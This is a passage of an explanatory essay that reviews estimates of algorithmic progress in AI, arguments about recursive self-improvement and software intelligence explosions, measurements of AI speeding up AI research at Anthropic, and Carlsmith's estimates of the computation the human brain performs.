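The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results, published between 2012 and 2023, on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and fitted equations that separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Their 90% range for the halving time is 2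 to 22 months, equivalent to a 64-fold to 1.5-fold reduction a year. According to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of them worked, they warned that the method doesn't cover tasks such as coding and mathematics.

A later estimate does include such tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that the score of a model m on a test b follows

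score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The common scale lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. They put algorithmic progress at about 6× a year, with a range of 1 to 50, and describe their results as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The scale also offers a way to notice a sudden discovery. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and a system of the kind Byrnes expects would stand far above that line.

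The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can reduce the computation needed to reproduce a capability after someone first reaches it. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least computation any model had yet used to reach that score and fits a line through those records from 2023 to 2025. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

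Individual lines ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. The author removed both and got an average of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other problems remain. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, and newer models often use more computation when they answer, which doesn't count as training.

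Catching up with an existing model is also easier than making a new discovery. Once a large model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller model looks very efficient, but someone first had to pay to train the larger one.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in computation | Range | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
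| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× | 6.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× | 3.9 years |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× | 2× to 200× (forecast) | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

The last column is a simple extrapolation from the central figures. By the 2024 estimate, someone who suddenly found an algorithm a thousand times more efficient would be more than six years ahead of everyone else. By the catch-up figures, the lead would be about two years, but catch-up progress may not be possible for a capability that no model has yet.

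### Gains that need a large budget

A small group can make a lucky discovery only if the gain is visible on a small budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether past gains were visible on such a budget. The 2024 estimate implies a total improvement of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tried to identify which inventions produced it.

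They first took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. All the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

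Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They describe such a gain with a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs computation C/f(C) to match the old one using C. For many improvements f stays about the same as C increases, but for the transformer it grows.

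They extended these curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that size, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives a gain of 352×. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between larger models and more training text, gives another 3.7×. Everything else they included gives 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two gains grow with the budget, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

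The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers a huge range. The result is also sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and it falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. But the difference between small and large budgets is hard to dismiss, because part of it appears within the experiments.

The choice of baseline also affects the yearly rates. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all have the same single improvement. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A developer could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress for years without anyone inventing anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of algorithms whose benefits depend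 on scale as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

The most important consequence for lucky discoveries is that a small trial can miss a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm could even make performance worse at small scale and better at large scale. A researcher with a small budget would probably discard it. The most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a recent Chinese model known for its efficiency, also work best at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Even so, at $3 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's final run alone would cost more than $8 million.

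Byrnes thinks this history is weak evidence about the algorithm he expects. He argues that a brain-like system would need very little computation, so researchers could test it at full size and improve it quickly. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the discovery will provide this efficiency.

### How much of the progress was new algorithms?

Many of the measured gains don't come from better learning algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the figures include better data. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved by less than 10× since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the right settings for it.

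Byrnes checks this against nanochat, which matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a drop of about 600×. He suggests that cheaper hardware could explain 6× of the drop, better learning algorithms 5×, tuning the software to the hardware 2.5× and better training text 8×. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible and didn't measure them separately.

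In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small models to compare the effects of changes in model design and in training text. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to the 2025-era OLMo-2, and the text from pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered collections drawn from the whole web. On what they call a naive interpretation, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Because the tests were small, they could miss design changes that help only in larger models, the problem Gundlach and colleagues found.

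Byrnes's accounting also leaves out reinforcement learning and other training that follows text prediction. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that these methods should count, because they let a small model do what previously required a much larger one. This seems right if the aim is to measure the resources a capability requires, since the total would otherwise omit some of the most important recent advances.

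The transformer was the only architectural change of its importance between 2012 and 2023. One such discovery in 11 years suggests a chance of roughly 9% per year, though an estimate based on a single event is very uncertain. Even the transformer's impact was gradual. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and its advantage grew over several years as budgets rose. An algorithm that went straight to human level would be a much bigger discovery, so the chance of finding one in a given year should be well below 9%.

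### Very small models on ARC puzzles

Two very small models did surprisingly well in 2025 on ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on the original puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden and 2% on a harder second set.

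Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, then simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on the original public puzzles and 8% on the harder ones. Both models are recursive, meaning they feed a draft answer back through the same small network many times, improving it at each pass.

The earlier model's developers had emphasised its two linked modules, one for slow planning and one for fast detail, loosely inspired by the brain. When ARC Prize replaced them with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score fell by only a few points. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, as did the training data, which included the worked examples from the test puzzles and many rotated and recoloured copies. The model never saw the final answers, but it could attempt a new puzzle only after training on that puzzle's examples.

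## Could a modest program improve itself to human level?

The Tiny Recursive Model improves its answers but not its own code. If a program could improve its code too, researchers might not have to find the algorithm for human-level AI themselves. They would only have to find a starting program that could write a slightly better successor, which would write a better one in turn, and so on up to human level. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The starting program could be much simpler than the final one, and so easier to find.

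Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces the idea of a self-improving program to Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that writing an intelligent program by hand would take about sixty people fifty years. Turing preferred to program the mind of a child and then educate it. Marvin Minsky and three colleagues listed self-improvement among seven topics for study in their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

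But Good's machine starts out far above human level. His argument is about what happens after someone has built it, and gives no reason to think that a modest program could reach human level by itself.

### Why early attempts stalled

By the time Hall wrote, many AI researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Programs had repeatedly improved for a while and then stalled. The best-known examples were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, from the 1970s and early 1980s. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by altering and combining short programs, and Eurisko could also alter the rules that guided its search. Both seemed to work well at first.

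Hall blames the size of the search. Everything such a program builds becomes another part it can combine with the rest. A program with 100 parts can string three together in a million ways, and one with 1,000 parts can do it in a billion ways, most of them useless. Genetic programming, which breeds programs through random variation and selection, reached the same limit.

A learner also needs assumptions to generalise from a few examples. Strong assumptions make it fast but confine it to problems where they hold, while weak ones make it too slow for anything large. Hall thinks science as a whole avoids this trap. One scientist may be stuck with the wrong assumptions for life, but a community can try many sets and eventually find one that works. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs, each about as capable as a research scientist. (He also predicted that early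 human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which looks wrong now that AI writes so much code.)

A program that tunes its own parameters is doing something much more limited than research. Every neural network tunes its parameters in training, but people choose its design, and improvement stops once the parameters are about as good as that design allows. A program that does research would have to work out why the design falls short, think of a new one, and judge from a small experiment whether the new design is worth testing in a large one.

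Some useful work lies in between, such as rewriting a piece of code to run faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of uneven help to cause "growth spurts" that may then stall. Suppose a system has two necessary processes that each use half the computation. If AI cuts one process's computation by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by just under half. It can't fall much further until AI can improve the other process too.

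### The condition for acceleration

Even if AI systems could do all of AI research, progress would accelerate only if their research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) study this case with the amount of hardware held fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

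They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Once AI supplies the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate.

Their toy example begins with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months, after which the hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings, however many there are, fit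 into eight months. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, though nobody knows how far above human level those limits are.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 37% less time.

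Eth and Davidson estimate r using work by Epoch AI that compares past gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. They add gains that these figures leave out, such as new capabilities, and guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software in general. They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power for experiments every year and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not. The final range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

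### The limit from fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The supply of research labour could therefore jump, but all those copies would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this limit with the CES production function, a standard formula in economics. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. The formula is

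Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, which here comes from AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of computing power and labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, labour can't fully make up for a lack of computing power, and the more negative ρ is, the more that shortage limits progress.

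With equal weights (α = 0.5), ρ = −0.2 and K fixed at 1, a 100-fold increase in labour makes L^ρ equal to 100^(−0.2), or about 0.40. The bracket is then the average of 1 and 0.40, which is 0.70, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives about 6. So 100 times the labour makes progress about 6 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5. Since 0.5^(−5) is 32, no amount of labour can make progress more than 32 times as fast.

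| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |

Changing ρ from −0.2 to 0 makes little difference at first, but it removes the ceiling on the pace of research. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has cited a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to ρ = −0.4, which would limit AI researchers to less than six times today's pace.

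Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but the argument requires extrapolating them over many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. Estimates of ρ rise towards zero in the longer run, as industries reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.

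Experiments also need less computation as algorithms improve. If training a given model takes half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It defines a software explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training computation within a year, without more hardware, and puts the chance of one despite the bottleneck at 10–40%.

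The point about experiments needing less compute is strong if small experiments are good enough, but they can miss gains that grow with the computing budget, as the transformer's did. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer near-full-size experiments than they could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. Eth and Davidson are more worried, noting that each increase in hardware may have made new easy discoveries available, which would stop if the hardware stopped growing.

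### Will ideas become too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises five objections to the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. First, the claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Third, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. For example, if nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, it runs only ten times faster. Fourth, energy, money and the laws of physics limit improvement. Fifth, large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

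As evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, he cites drug and semiconductor research. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

However, this doesn't show that r is below 1. Chips kept improving very quickly through that fall in productivity. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate, which they think may be somewhat too high, that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative hardware research. The returns condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find. It depends on whether they get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

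The objection about performance is also uncertain, because whether "intelligence" grows quickly depends partly on how one measures it. Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

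Thorstad is more convincing about how long the acceleration would have to last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and pointed to the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objections are therefore most damaging to the idea of a modest starting program, since it would have the furthest to go.

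In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to automate more and more research but thinks the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up because improvements keep getting harder, so faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. He also cites OpenAI's record of its models' work on real research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, whereas the trend on coding benchmarks would suggest about four hours for one of OpenAI's recent models.

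The tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, and a model that needs one small correction counts as failing to work unaided. Still, a 16-fold gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of research ability.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that AI recently became so good at, because much of it consists of persistently collecting easy discoveries. If so, AI's performance on research tasks could improve as abruptly as it did in mathematics. Unlike mathematicians checking a proof, though, AI researchers often have to run a large experiment to check an idea.

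### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

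Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so the number is only a rough guide. Naam observes that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that AI completed autonomously.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about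 1.7 times (1 plus 80% of 0.9), which is consistent with the system card's finding of less than a doubling. Given the uncertainty, AI's contribution could also be more than a doubling. Thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

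An acceleration doesn't have to be self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to that point. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to that score. The loop sustains itself only if those points raise research productivity by about the same factor, or roughly 15% per point. They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

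By that calculation the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger, compared with Naam's 5 to 10 times. The inputs are too poor to rule out either estimate. Self-reported gains are especially unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

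### What the starting program must be able to do

These calculations all start with AI that is more capable than a modest program. Eth and Davidson assume AI that can already do every part of AI research, and the L in Forethought's formula includes only labour that can do the work. A million copies of a program that can't design a useful experiment add almost nothing to L. Until a program can do some research, people have to make the discoveries, and that takes nearly as much effort as it would have without self-improvement.

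But AI research might require less than full human ability. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and at other work with answers that are easy to check, but not at everything else people do. Such a system might discover the learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing even if it couldn't run a restaurant. The threshold would then fall to whatever it takes to build an automated AI researcher and run its experiments.

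That could be a real saving, but probably not enough for a simple program on a desktop computer to reach human level. The systems that speed up AI research in 2026 come from companies with enormous computing budgets, and these systems still depend on people for the most important contributions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR's report as confirming that dependence. The evidence so far suggests that self-improvement matters mainly once a system is already close to human level in research, when it could greatly shorten the remaining work.

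## How much computation the human brain performs

The number of automated researchers a company's chips could run depends on how much computation each one needs. Nobody has built a human-level AI to measure, so most estimates start from the brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain can do. He warns that these experts may lean towards low figures.

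### Why the brain's computation is enough but may not be necessary

A computer that reproduced all the cell activity the human brain's abilities depend on would have the same abilities. The amount of computation this requires is therefore enough for human-level AI, given the right software.

The brain may perform far more computation than the minimum needed for human-level AI. Part of the brain, for example, handles jobs such as smell that an artificial scientist could do without. Carlsmith also avoids giving a single number of FLOP/s that is "equivalent" to the brain, because the brain doesn't work by adding and multiplying stored numbers.

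Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient one possible and uses most of the brain's resources. For those tasks, the amount of computation sufficient to match the brain would also be roughly the minimum needed. Carlsmith didn't investigate whether this is true. It seems less likely to be true of scientific research, which evolution never selected for.

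### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. The total depends heavily on the level of detail. He cites one estimate of 10⁴³ FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. He leaves out most of that detail because a model needs only to reproduce the signals that cells send to each other. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing those signals.

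His total has four parts:

total = signals at synapses + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

For the synapses, he first estimates how many spikes arrive each second. The total ranges from 10¹³, if there are 10¹⁴ synapses and each receives 0.1 spikes a second on average, to 10¹⁵, if there are 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives one.

Many older estimates used a much higher firing rate, often around 100 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie's estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes a second. Recordings tend to give higher rates, partly because they are more likely to pick up active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a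 cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

The next factor is the number of FLOP needed each time a spike reaches a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. In the simplest model this is a single addition, which takes 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. His upper figure of 100 FLOP covers an estimate of 40 FLOP for modelling how a spike's effect changes over 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for things he may have missed. Multiplying the low figures together gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10¹⁷.

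This calculation counts no computation at a synapse between incoming spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second regardless of how active the brain is, so counting this way can raise the total by a few orders of magnitude.

Firing decisions look cheap at first, because the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But a simulated neuron may have to check whether it should fire hundreds or thousands of times a second, even if it fires only once in several seconds. The cost of each check depends on the model:

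- A simple unit of the kind in today's neural networks takes about 1 FLOP per check. At 100 checks a second, 10¹¹ neurons need 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- A model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond and reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The whole brain then needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

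Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and uses its computing requirement as his upper figure. Simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well. In one test on retinal cells, the predictions had an 80% correlation with the real responses, and the cells' responses to repeated showings of the same film had only an 85 to 90% correlation with one another. However, many such tests use cells in a dish, and nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs in a living animal. Researchers also needed a large artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, including its dendrites (the branches that receive signals). At that rate the whole brain would need about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, far more than Carlsmith's upper figure.

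Learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain does it. Many of the changes involved are slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5% of the small spines on which many synapses sit appear or disappear in two weeks. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent activity might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The usual training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, the same range as for the signal itself, but calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the gates that let charge into a cell. Ion channels far outnumber synapses, so including them would raise the figure.

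| Part of the estimate | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10¹³ spikes × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ spikes × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Firing decisions | 10¹¹ neurons × 100 FLOP/s = 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹¹ neurons × 1.2 million FLOP/s ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Learning | 10¹³ spikes × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ spikes × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

The columns add up to about 3×10¹³ and 3×10¹⁷, which Carlsmith rounds to the nearest order of magnitude, giving a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He adds nothing for other signalling, such as signalling through slow chemical messengers or non-neuronal cells, because he expects it to need much less computation than the synapses do.

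### Why 10¹⁵ is his best guess

A simple calculation gives an estimate in the middle of the range. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike a second, and each spike takes 10 FLOP to model, then modelling the synapses takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Modelling the neurons with Izhikevich's model takes about the same. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a machine to match the brain, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

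These probabilities are judgements, and they partly reflect that Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. Biology that is not yet understood could raise the figure. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program may not have to model each one. Evolution was also limited to cells that can grow, repair themselves and run on very little energy, and it could never start again with a new design. Applying the same method to an ordinary computer, by counting its parts and how often they switch, could overestimate how many FLOP/s it can do. Carlsmith notes, though, that it is generally easier to argue that an amount is enough than that it is strictly necessary.

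Experts' starting assumptions also affect their estimates. Some begin with a simple model of the neuron and add detail only when the evidence requires it, while others begin with the full biology and want proof before they leave anything out. There is so little evidence that people in both groups can keep their original views.

### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer uses for that job, and scales the result up to the whole brain. This avoids modelling neurons.

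The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before sending them to the brain. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Moravec used figures like this to forecast when computers would match people, and he argued that computing power set the pace of AI. By 2020, Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. No human-level AI followed, so either his figure was too low or computing power was not the main thing missing.

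The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adjusts to different lighting. Estimates based on recent neural networks that predict its output more accurately range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times his figure. Carlsmith suspects these networks use much more computation than the job needs.

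Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds another large uncertainty. The ratio of brain to retina is between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With this range, Moravec's retina figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain, and the neural-network estimates imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain and learns less, so it may be a poor sample.

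Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He guessed that matching people fully would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that recognising pictures uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10¹² by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses give 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

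Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", but to get a figure well above 10¹⁷, he would have to assume that the network does only a tiny fraction of what even a small part of the visual cortex does. He takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't far too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics may set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, enough to erase about 7×10²¹ bits each second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ if each FLOP erases eight bits, and to about 10¹⁹ if the computer multiplies numbers the way today's chips do.

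This doesn't strictly limit what a computer would need to match the brain. In theory, a very complicated computation can erase few bits, so the brain could be doing something that takes more FLOP/s than the limit allows. But several of the experts were confident that the real requirement is far lower, because the brain uses much more than the minimum energy. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times the basic unit of heat energy in Landauer's formula. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that some of this energy only moves a signal along a nerve fibre, which involves no calculation.

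The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, starts from how quickly information moves around the brain. A well-designed computer roughly balances communication and arithmetic, since fast arithmetic units sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. So the speed of the brain's communication might indicate how much computing it does.

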